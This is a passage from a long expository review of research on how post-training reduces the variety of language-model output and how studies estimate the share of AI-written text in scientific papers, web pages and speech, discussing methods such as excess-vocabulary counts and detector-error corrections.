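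GX-Chen and colleagues therefore look at the ratios between answers. If two answers have the same starting probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, the better one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays as it was in the starting model, whatever $\beta$ is. They count this second case as a failure of variety too, because an unusual correct solution to a mathematics problem stays rare. For imitating human writing, however, keeping the starting ratios is ideal if the starting model had them right, so only unequal rewards are a problem.

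Even with equal rewards, real training may not reach that outcome. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the ratios among the right ones unchanged. A real network can usually only approximate that distribution. The paper compares two approximations in an example with three right answers and two wrong ones. The first gives right answers 93% of the time, in nearly the ideal proportions. The second gives right answers 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. For a small enough $\beta$, the second scores better on the training objective, because an occasional wrong answer lowers the score more than losing nearly all the variety does.

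## At which stage is variety lost, and can it be recovered?

Preference training can narrow a model's output, but it doesn't explain every case of narrow output. In 2022, users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 repeated itself more than the older base model, davinci. When they asked text-davinci-002 for a random number between 0 and 100, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. Davinci spread its probability much more evenly. Many people assumed that RLHF, a form of preference training, had caused the difference, until OpenAI disclosed that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 only on example answers.

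Text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, didn't favour 97 when researchers gave it the same prompt. They also compared the two models with code-davinci-002, the base model both actually came from, on four prompts. The model trained on examples gave sharply concentrated answers to two of the prompts, and the base model didn't tend to be the most varied of the three. Four prompts are very few, but enough to show that RLHF couldn't be the whole explanation.

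Ratings still influenced text-davinci-002, because some of its training examples were model-written answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers say "look at", 30% "examine" and 10% "delve into", and that raters give top marks to 20%, 40% and 60% of these answers respectively. The top-rated answers are then 40% "look at", 40% "examine" and 20% "delve into". A model trained on them shifts towards the wording raters prefer, even without a reward model.

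Tests with random numbers also look at only a word or two, and a model can have many options for each word but still end up writing about the same thing every time. OpenAI once trained a model too hard on a score for positive sentiment, and its stories turned into wedding parties whatever the prompt. Researchers have to compare whole answers to detect that kind of sameness.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first controlled comparison of the training stages. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety when the model followed general instructions.

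### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss in the most detail so far. It uses 13 versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both are trained on example answers, then on preferences with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

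Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including news summaries, stories, mathematics and programming. The main measure was the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, calculated from embeddings. Three other measures covered the variety of wording, contradictions between answers, and the effective number of different answers. That number is 1 if all 16 answers are identical, 2 if they form two equal groups of identical answers with nothing in common between the groups, and 16 if they are all unrelated.

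Here is how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or added, averaged over the tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the Think line loses its variety when it is trained on example answers, and the Instruct line during preference training. The conclusion about the Instruct line needs correcting, because preference training causes its largest drop only when measured from the Think model its developers started with. That model had already been trained on its own example answers and kept only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on a second set of examples raised this to 62%, preference training lowered it to 39%, and the Instruct line ended at 34%. Measured from the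 base model, the Instruct line also loses more from training on example answers, 38 points against 23 from preference training.

Two closely related reasoning models wrote the 2.3 million examples for Think, while the 2.2 million for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the Think examples narrowed the model's output and the Instruct examples widened it again. That is plausible, but Think and Instruct also started from different models, and the study didn't swap the examples while keeping everything else the same.

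A smaller experiment did isolate the effect of the examples. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 200,000 synthetic short stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. Log loss should produce this result even without human preference ratings, since a model that matches a narrow set of examples will itself be narrow.

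Stories are more relevant to human style than mathematics is, and the example answers matter even more for them. These are Karouzos and colleagues' results for prompts from a Reddit writing forum.

| Model | Average distance between stories | Effective number of different stories out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.54 | 6.9 |
| Think, after example answers | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Think, after preference training | 0.21 | 2.6 |
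| Think, final | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Instruct, after example answers | 0.28 | 3.2 |
| Instruct, after preference training | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| Instruct, final | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Six RL-Zero models | 0.52 to 0.55 | 6.7 to 7.0 |

Most of the drop in distance came before preference training began, 88% of it in the Think line and 78% in the Instruct line. Meanwhile, the variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final models therefore told more similar stories in more varied words. The base model may have scored low on wording because it repeated itself in loops, which is common at the study's fairly low temperature of 0.6.

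Readers would not miss some of the lost variety. An automatic judge preferred both final models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, but preferred the RL-Zero models' stories only about half the time. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the variety lost by removing errors from the variety lost among correct answers. They calculated that the loss among correct answers made up over 80% of the total in a test of following formatting instructions, but under 10% in one programming test. Stories have no correct answer, so the same method can't show how much of the base model's variety was just incoherence.

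The RL-Zero models kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety, even though their reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mathematically, removing that penalty leads to a single best text, but only at the end point of training with one best-scoring answer. Here many different solutions could earn full marks, training stopped long before any end point, and most of the rewards were unrelated to stories. Reinforcement learning could still reduce variety on the tasks it did reward. In the Instruct line, it cut the distance between answers to school mathematics problems from 0.141 to 0.078.

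### Could the request be responsible?

A rival explanation is that models write distinctively because of what people ask them for. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) calls this context shift. The training text contains many kinds of documents, but users mostly want explanations, and explanatory text has more headings, lists and formal phrases than the average web page. A model could therefore reproduce explanatory writing perfectly and still use headings far more often than its training text as a whole. Mahapatra adds that some features make their own repetition more likely, as when a model writes the first item of a numbered list and the next item becomes very likely.

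The first part of this argument is sound. In the earlier example, a perfect model that gets only academic requests uses "delve into" 20% of the time, twice the rate in the mixed corpus.

There is a limit to how much context shift can explain, though. Suppose explanatory text makes up a share $w$ of the corpus and uses a feature at rate $e$. Even if no other text uses that feature, the rate in the whole corpus is $we$, so

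$$\frac{\text{rate in explanatory text}}{\text{rate in the whole corpus}} \le \frac{1}{w}$$

If a tenth of the corpus is explanatory, a faithful model writing explanations can use a feature at most ten times as often as the corpus does. Across 13 models, Mahapatra found that "delve into" appeared at an average of 37 times the corpus rate and headings at 169 times. For context shift alone to produce these figures, the relevant kind of text would have to make up at most 2.7% of the corpus for "delve into" and 0.6% for headings. That is possible, since requests can select narrow kinds of writing. But the training text of most of the models is secret, and Mahapatra used an older public collection, the Pile, in its place. Some of the apparent increase could come from differences between the Pile and the models' actual training text.

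Mahapatra goes further and argues that post-training doesn't make the style more extreme, based on a comparison of four base models with their assistant versions. For each model, Mahapatra divided the rate of each of 24 features by its rate in human text and averaged the ratios.

| Model | Base version | Assistant version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% |
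| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% |

Three of the four averages more than doubled after post-training, but the 24 ratios behind each average vary so widely that the test found none of the four changes statistically significant. This result is therefore weak evidence for Mahapatra's conclusion that post-training has no effect. The OLMo assistant, for example, used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human text, and this one feature contributes about 87 of its average of 104.6. On a logarithmic scale, which is less sensitive to such extremes, the typical change is an increase of about 2.9 times, although with four models even this could be chance. By Mahapatra's account, only the two Llama assistants had gone through RLHF, and their averages moved in opposite directions.

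Context shift also can't explain why detectors flagged Anand and colleagues' assistants far more often than the base models, even when both continued the same plain text. It probably explains some of the difference between a chatbot's answers and the average web page, though.

### Asking for several answers at once

Post-training might have erased the missing answers or only made them unlikely. If they are only unlikely, a different request or a little further training should bring them back.

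*Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that attributes sameness to raters' taste for typical text, proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke, then picks one at random using those probabilities. According to the paper, the most typical answer to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most typical answer to a request for five jokes and their probabilities is a varied list, since repeating the same joke five times would be very strange.

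In the three-phrase example, a model that has learned to write "look at" 78% of the time might still give the figures 60%, 30% and 10% when asked how often writers use each phrase. Choosing phrases at random in those proportions would then undo the narrowing. In the paper's experiments, creative writing produced with this method was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as writing produced by a direct request, and the gain was larger for more capable models.

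So the models can still produce alternatives that they almost never give when asked for one answer. This is evidence that variety is suppressed, but it doesn't show that the models' range of answers matches the human range. A request for several answers strongly implies that they should differ, and the probabilities a model states may not match how often people would give each answer.

Springer and colleagues tested two related methods on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", either directly, after brainstorming ideas, or several in a row with an instruction to vary them. Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Writing several stories in a row gave the most variety, but the assistants'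 stories were still much less varied than the base models'.

The gap also grew with model size. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants told less varied ones. Llama assistants that wrote several stories in a row were an exception, with roughly constant variety. The overall pattern fits the earlier finding that Google's larger Gemma 2 assistant repeated itself more than the smallest one. Springer and colleagues attribute the pattern to larger models fitting their post-training examples more closely. In their own training runs, the versions that predicted the post-training text best had the least varied output, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further.

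Another way to change the request is to make a reasoning model answer without reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues did this with the Think models and report that variety never recovered, but their figures for the final Think model show a partial recovery on summaries. On one collection of Reddit posts, the distance between summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On two collections of news articles, the model regained 69% and 21% of the lost variety. The summaries also got worse. For the Reddit posts, the share that an automatic judge preferred to a human reference fell from 38% to 12.5%, so the extra variety may be mostly bad summaries. In story writing, where quality barely changed, the model regained only 13% of the lost variety.

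### When instructions stop working

These methods all depend on the model's ability to follow the prompt, which strong enough training can also weaken. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained models to take one side of a disagreement over values and then asked them to take the other.

The questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that puts the group first and one that puts the individual first. There were six such contrasts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of each one. They then gave the models new questions in three forms:

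1. A neutral question, to see which side the model took by default.
2. The same question with an instruction to answer by a stated principle, such as personal autonomy. A model passed only if it could follow both sides.
3. A question about which of the two options matched the principle, without asking the model to adopt it.

Very early in training on example answers, the models took the trained side on nearly all the neutral questions, as intended. But as training continued, they also became worse at following an instruction to take the other side, and eventually took the trained side whichever principle the prompt named. Preference training had the same effects, which grew stronger when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

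Most failures occurred because the model could no longer identify which option belonged to the other side, rather than because it refused to take that side. The ability to match options to principles declined almost in step with the ability to follow those principles.

This apparent loss was easy to reverse. Dierking and colleagues took Llama 3.1 models whose scores on both abilities had fallen to nearly zero and trained them briefly to match options to principles. After a small number of updates, both scores rose to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. So little training is unlikely to have taught the models six contrasts in cultural values from scratch. In free-form answers, some models could still argue for a side whose option they no longer chose, although this ability also declined with further training.

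The evidence therefore favours suppression, with some reservations. The repair used questions about both sides, so it supplied some of the missing information. Those questions were also worded much like the instructions, so the models may partly have learned to handle that kind of prompt. The experiment was about values and pushed models in one direction much more consistently than a developer would, so a deployed assistant has probably lost less. Even if no prompt brings out a certain kind of answer, a user can't conclude that the model has lost the ability to give it.

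### Retraining on what people say

A more direct remedy is to train the assistant on answers from the people it should resemble. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. In the three-phrase example, two writers match with probability 0.46. The sharpened model writes "look at" 80% of the time, and two of its answers match with probability 0.665. The model's probability is 1.45 times the writers', and any ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than the writers.

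The paper proves that the two matching chances can differ by at most $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence from the human answers to the model. The divergence for a pair of independent answers is $2D$, so Pinsker's inequality limits the difference to $\sqrt{2D/2}$, which equals $\sqrt{D}$. In the example, $D$ is 0.105, so the difference can be at most 0.32, and the actual difference is 0.205. Training on human answers lowers $D$, so it must eventually bring the model's variety to the human level, whether it started too low or too high.

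The experiments used four open assistants with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and three large opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one survey question. Before training, three of the models gave matching answers more often than people in the group did, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. After training on about 3,000 human answers, every model's median ratio on every survey was within 10% of 1, and it stayed there with more data.

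Training on a small dataset could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5 2B began closest to that level, but the first few examples raised its ratio to as much as 2.22 before it came down again. On programming problems, where the researchers compared program structure, the median ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64. The two Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers and the two Gemma models less varied, and training moved all four towards 1.

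These results show that assistants can be as varied as people. They don't show whether the human range had survived inside the models, because the training supplied it again. Having the same matching chance as people is also a weak form of agreement, because if a model swapped the writers' shares of "examine" and "delve into", two of its outputs would still match as often as two of theirs. Survey answers and programs are also much easier to compare than prose.

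### Protecting variety during training

Post-training teaches a model two things at once, how to respond well and what to respond with. Springer and colleagues try to separate them. If $z$ is the content of a response, such as its topic and setting, and $y$ is the text, the probability of a response to a request $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $R$ is the choice of content and $Q$ is the way of writing it up. Ordinary training on example answers changes both, so if most of the example stories take place in a cottage, the model also learns to set its stories in cottages. The researchers wanted the model to learn the new $Q$ but keep its old $R$.

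In their method, each pretraining passage is preceded by short labels for features such as topic, location and the people involved, so the model learns to predict the labels as well as the text. The example answers in post-training also have labels, but at this stage the model is trained to predict only the answers. When the finished model gets a request, it first writes its own labels and then a response that fits them. For example, one model wrote the location "Baghdad" and the name "Mir Hussein", then began a story about a woman called Amira.

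| Model with 2.5 billion parameters | Entropy of story attributes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.56 |
| Ordinary training on example answers | 6.88 |
| Training with labels | 8.30 |
| Training with labels, but no labels written before the story | 7.01 |

The labels removed about 85% of the gap between the assistant and the base model, and average accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost unchanged. The last two rows come from the same trained model. When it skipped the labels, it still had its range of content but hardly showed it in the stories. This is a clear case of suppression, though the researchers had built this model to keep its range. When they used the labels only in post-training, on an ordinary base model, they gained little, so existing assistants can't get the benefit without new pretraining. The models were also small, and variety of subject doesn't guarantee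 a good story, as in one printed example where "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another".

A cruder approach is to reward unpredictability itself. Mahapatra trained models with 410 million parameters from scratch, adding a bonus for entropy to the training objective. The strongest bonus raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.28 to 0.80, though random words would score even higher. It also raised perplexity on real text from 48 to 787, so the model became much worse at predicting what people write. A bonus a fiftieth as strong raised perplexity only to 54, but variety increased less.

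Dierking and colleagues propose to reward good answers as usual and add a penalty when the mix of viewpoints departs from a target that the developer has chosen. They prove that the best model under this rule changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Within a viewpoint, the answers keep the proportions that ordinary reward training would give them. If reward training alone would give viewpoint $s$ a share $p(s)$, and its target share is $t(s)$, the new share is proportional to

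$$p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,t(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. Suppose reward training would produce a split of 98% to 2% and the target is an even split. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the result is about 87.5% to 12.5%, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ it is about 60% to 40%. In a preliminary test on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the method pushed answers towards the rewarded side of one contrast in values while moving the mix on another closer to its target. A developer could set targets for features of style in the same way, but would need a representative sample of human writing to take them from.

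## How much has published writing changed since ChatGPT?

Words that assistants use more often than people do have become much more common in published text, but this doesn't show that people have changed how they write, because models wrote or edited some of that text. If people use a word once per 10,000 words, models use it 20 times per 10,000, and a tenth of the text is machine-written, the observed rate is 2.9 per 10,000, even though people use the word no more than before. The rate would be the same if nobody used a model and people had started using the word 2.9 times as often.

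Word counts alone can't distinguish these two cases. Most studies therefore assume that people's own usage followed its earlier trend, and attribute the rest of the change to models.

### Surplus words in biomedical papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method for estimating how many people a pandemic has killed, which compares the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They used 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and did the following for each of 26,657 words:

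1. They calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained the word.
2. They extended the line from the 2021 share through the 2022 share to 2024, to estimate what would have happened without chatbots.
3. They compared the real share in 2024 with this estimate, both as a ratio and as a difference.

"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected and "underscores" 13.8 times. For common words, the difference between the actual and expected share of abstracts is more informative than the ratio. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

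Scientific vocabulary is always changing, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. In 2021, during the COVID pandemic, 190 words exceeded their expected share by an unusually large amount, compared with 454 in 2024. Nearly all the pandemic words related to subject matter, such as "respiratory", while nearly all the 2024 words related to style. Two-thirds of the 379 style words were verbs. Style words fit any topic, so a new research topic can't easily explain their increase.

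If people's own word use continued on its earlier trend, the surplus also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that went through a model. If authors had used models on only 5% of abstracts, the models could have added "potential" to at most 5% of them. Combining words raises the minimum, since an abstract without one of them may contain another. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", the surplus was 13.4 points. Kobak and colleagues average the two and conclude that models processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

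The minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words, so they may not use models that much less.

### From a minimum to an estimate

The true share is probably well above 13.5%, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words, or edit one that would have contained them anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, try to correct for this. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in their collection contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. Models could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. To produce a surplus of 17 points, authors must have used models on at least 17/67, or 25%, of all abstracts. If $q$ is the observed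 share and $p$ the expected one, the new minimum for $\beta$, the share of texts that a model wrote or edited, is

$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

This minimum is close to the true share if nearly every edited text contains at least one word on the list. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for the list that gave the highest minimum without too much statistical error, and used that minimum as their estimate. For December 2025, they estimate that authors had used models on 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. A paper counts even if a model polished only one paragraph. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

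Dividing by $1-p$ makes these estimates very sensitive to the expected share. In 2025, 95% of full papers contained at least one word from a fixed list, and the estimate for the year was 68%, which implies an expected share of about 84%. If changes in people's own writing had raised the expected share to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. That test couldn't have exposed this problem because it used word frequencies from simulated human texts instead of extrapolating a trend.

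The formula also assumes that authors who use models would otherwise have written like everyone else. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained a word on the list, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. Authors in the other countries also seem to use models more, so papers written with models would otherwise have been less likely than the average paper to contain such a word, which makes the combined estimate too high. Calculated separately, the estimates for 2025 are 37% for mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. Weighting these by each group's number of papers from 2017 to 2025 gives about 61%, instead of the combined 68%.

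When authors delete words that models overuse, they lower the estimate of model use. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used models for help with writing. It is therefore plausible that most biomedical papers now involve a model, but 89% may be too high.

### Comparing published text with known machine text

Another approach is to measure the models' word frequencies directly. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated scientific text with a model, then counted the words in that text and in real papers from 2020. For each later month, they calculated which mixture of the two best matched the published text. In the invented example, where people use a word once and models use it 20 times, an observed rate of 2.9 gives a machine share of (2.9 − 1)/(20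 − 1), or 10%. The real method combines evidence from many words.

The study covered 1.12 million papers. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to other kinds of writing in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. These are some estimates from both papers.

| Text | Date | Share written or substantially changed by models |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% |
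| Abstracts in Nature journals | September 2024 | 8.9% |
| Mathematics abstracts | September 2024 | 7.7% |
| Corporate press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% |
| Complaints to a US consumer finance agency | August 2024 | 17.7% |
| United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% |
| Job advertisements by small firms | October 2023 | 5% to 10% |

In tests on scientific text with a known share of machine text, the method's error was always below 3.5 percentage points. For several groups of papers from November 2022, it estimated a share of 2.4% to 3.4%, when the true share was probably close to zero. The small figures in the table could therefore be too high by a substantial fraction.

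The results also depend on which models and instructions researchers use to generate the machine text. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that used this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35% and 18%. The table's figures for scientific papers are shares of sentences, so they should be lower than the share of papers in which a model changed anything.

Growth in the use of language models slowed sharply in complaints and press releases from late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people willing to use models had already started, or that newer models' writing had become harder to distinguish from people's. A method that looks for the wording of particular models could also miss writers who switch to others. Later studies found rapid growth in scientific papers and web pages, so the slowdown is poor evidence that use of models had reached its limit.

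### The rise and fall of "delve"

Between 2022 and 2024, the use of "delve" in academic writing increased by 1,360% and "underscore" by 1,062%, while "investigate" increased by only 8.9%, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025). "Delve" and "underscore" also began to appear together, and the correlation between them rose from 0.02 to 0.31. Models adding several of their usual words to the same papers would have this effect, but authors imitating the models' style would have a similar one.

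Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in 1.29 million abstracts from 2018 to 2024 on the preprint server arXiv. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words became less common from April 2024, while "significant", another word that ChatGPT overuses, continued to become more common.

Geng and Trotta think authors had learned to avoid the best-known signs of ChatGPT. Studies had identified such words in March and April 2024, whereas "significant" is too common to make readers suspicious. The decline began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, although other researchers had attributed it to that model. Authors can avoid these words and still use ChatGPT. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "intricate" and three other words, it used them less but didn't stop completely.

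Newer models also give authors different wording. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models of different ages rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022. The newer models had mostly stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Older and newer models also differed in how often they used "together", and the word's frequency in real abstracts fell sharply and then rose again. Authors had little reason to avoid "together" as a sign of AI, so a change of models explains this pattern better than deliberate avoidance does. Some newer models also tend to put "via" and "beyond" in titles, and both words rose well above their earlier trends in real titles from 2025.

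Both explanations are probably right. Avoidance fits the timing of the first decline, and newer models help explain why "delve" didn't come back. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) compares nine three-year periods and finds that style words in computer science abstracts rose and then fell much more often after ChatGPT's release than before. It suggests that writers may be adapting to detection, but a succession of models that overuse different words would produce the same pattern. Either way, a decline in "delve" doesn't mean that authors are using models less, and studies that count a fixed list of words will increasingly underestimate model use.

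### Signs of AI on the web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, ran 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots through an AI-text detector called Open Pangram. The detector flagged about 1% of pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake, and 10% in the July 2026 snapshot.

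Many pages in a new snapshot are older than ChatGPT. The detector flagged 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of all pages have a date that software can read, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages aren't a random sample of the web.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted four supposed signs of AI in the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. These are the rates per 10,000 words for three of them.

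| Six months from | Em dashes | AI vocabulary | "It's not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| July 2023 | 4.2 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| January 2024 | 5.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| July 2024 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| January 2025 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| July 2025 | 8.6 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | 11.2 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

The vocabulary list has 27 entries, from "delve" and "tapestry" to ordinary words such as "key". The listed words became nearly twice as common during 2023, while em dashes began rising steadily only in 2025. From late 2025 to early 2026, the listed words and "not just X" became slightly rarer, even though em dashes and the share of flagged pages continued to rise. As with "delve", newer models or more careful writers could be responsible. Bestvater and colleagues give no margins of error, so such small declines may also be partly due to chance.

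Em dash use could have grown without people changing their own punctuation. If people still use 5.8 per 10,000 words and a third of the text is machine-written, the machine text would need about 22 per 10,000 words to bring the overall rate to 11.2. Several of the assistants in Freeburg's study of essays used more than that.

### Allowing for detector errors

The share of pages that a detector flags isn't the share that models wrote. If the detector catches a share $s$ of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share $e$ of human ones, and it flags a share $f$ overall, then the true share is

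$$\theta = \frac{f-e}{s-e}$$

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a more elaborate version of this correction on 5.1 million pages in many languages. They estimated $e$ from pages Common Crawl collected before 2022, and $s$ from text of known origin. They conclude that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Among English pages, the figure was 32.8%.

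The 32.8% estimate is more than three times Pew's 10% for English pages, although both studies used Open Pangram. AI-written pages that the detector missed can explain only part of the gap. In one of Visokay and colleagues' tests, it caught 72% of fully AI-written English texts. Correcting for that detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. The corrected figure would reach 32.8% only if the detector missed over 70% of AI-written pages.

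The studies also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which were 42% of the total. If the same proportion of Pew's pages were that short and the detector flagged none of them, it would have flagged 17% of the rest, or about 22% after correction. The remaining difference could come from how the studies extracted text and set the detector's threshold. Visokay and colleagues' settings wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English-only pages and 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language, so their result depends on a much larger correction than Pew's. Pew's figure is probably too low because it isn't adjusted for pages the detector missed, but it isn't clear by how much.

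Pew checked Open Pangram against a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. Judging by Pew's figures, they would agree on about 90% by chance, because both classify most pages as human. Some of the agreement may also come from shared mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that a later commercial version tended to miss the same machine-written texts as Open Pangram.

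Agreement between unrelated detectors is better evidence of AI writing than one detector's result. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) tested 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. GPTZero flagged 156 and Binoculars flagged 96. Both flagged 45 of the same articles, compared with about five expected by chance. Among articles from before March 2022, GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars flagged 31, with none in common, so their false alarms seem to have had different causes.

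Detectors can also miss a change that is obvious from word counts. Geng and Trotta found that the average score that the detector Binoculars gave real scientific abstracts did not change over the years, and that revising the abstracts with GPT-4o mini had little effect on the score.

### Which pages count

Estimates also depend on whether researchers count new pages or all existing ones. The marketing agency Graphite examined more than 55,000 web articles with publication dates. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened*, the share of new articles written mostly by AI had been steady at around 50% since January 2025. Visokay and colleagues, who count old pages as well, found that the AI share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

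The machine-written share of all pages can rise even if the machine-written share of new pages stays the same. Suppose 10% of the web is machine-written, and each year a fifth of it is replaced by new pages, half of which are machine-written. The total rises to 18% after one year and about 24% after two. But the yearly increase shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6.4, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up. Either Graphite's articles aren't typical of new pages or people have been adding new pages faster.

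Counting every page equally probably overstates how much AI text a typical reader sees. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by the number and importance of the sites linking to them. They estimate that in August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the most prominent sites contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least prominent, which include many small businesses and personal sites. The least prominent 99% of sites accounted for 79% of the growth since 2021. Graphite also reported that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google Search.

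## Are people picking up the models' words in speech?

You can't tell from word counts in published text whether an author has picked up "delve" or just left it in a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote. Unscripted speech is a better test, because speakers can't paste in a model's answer.

Prepared speech is almost as weak a test as writing. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) identified at least one AI-generated paragraph in over 15% of recent motions in the UK parliament and over 9% in Sweden's, and a politician could also read out a speech that a model wrote. Geng, Chen and colleagues found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words such as "significant" had become more common in 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences, where many speakers use scripts.

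### From academic talks to podcasts

*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies and was thoroughly revised in July 2026. The original preprint covered about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and estimated that "delve" was 48% more common 18 months after ChatGPT's release than its earlier trend would suggest. But the researchers had not removed scripted talks, and they heard the word both in spontaneous conversation and in talks read from a manuscript.

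The 2026 version relies mainly on 824,634 English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026, totaling 737,083 hours. Software checked ten minutes from the middle of each episode for at least two speakers and four exchanges. A second program then rated how spontaneous the middle of the episode sounded. The researchers trained it on 399 episodes that three people had rated by how often speakers hesitated, repeated themselves or corrected themselves. The program was about 90% accurate at the cut-off they chose.

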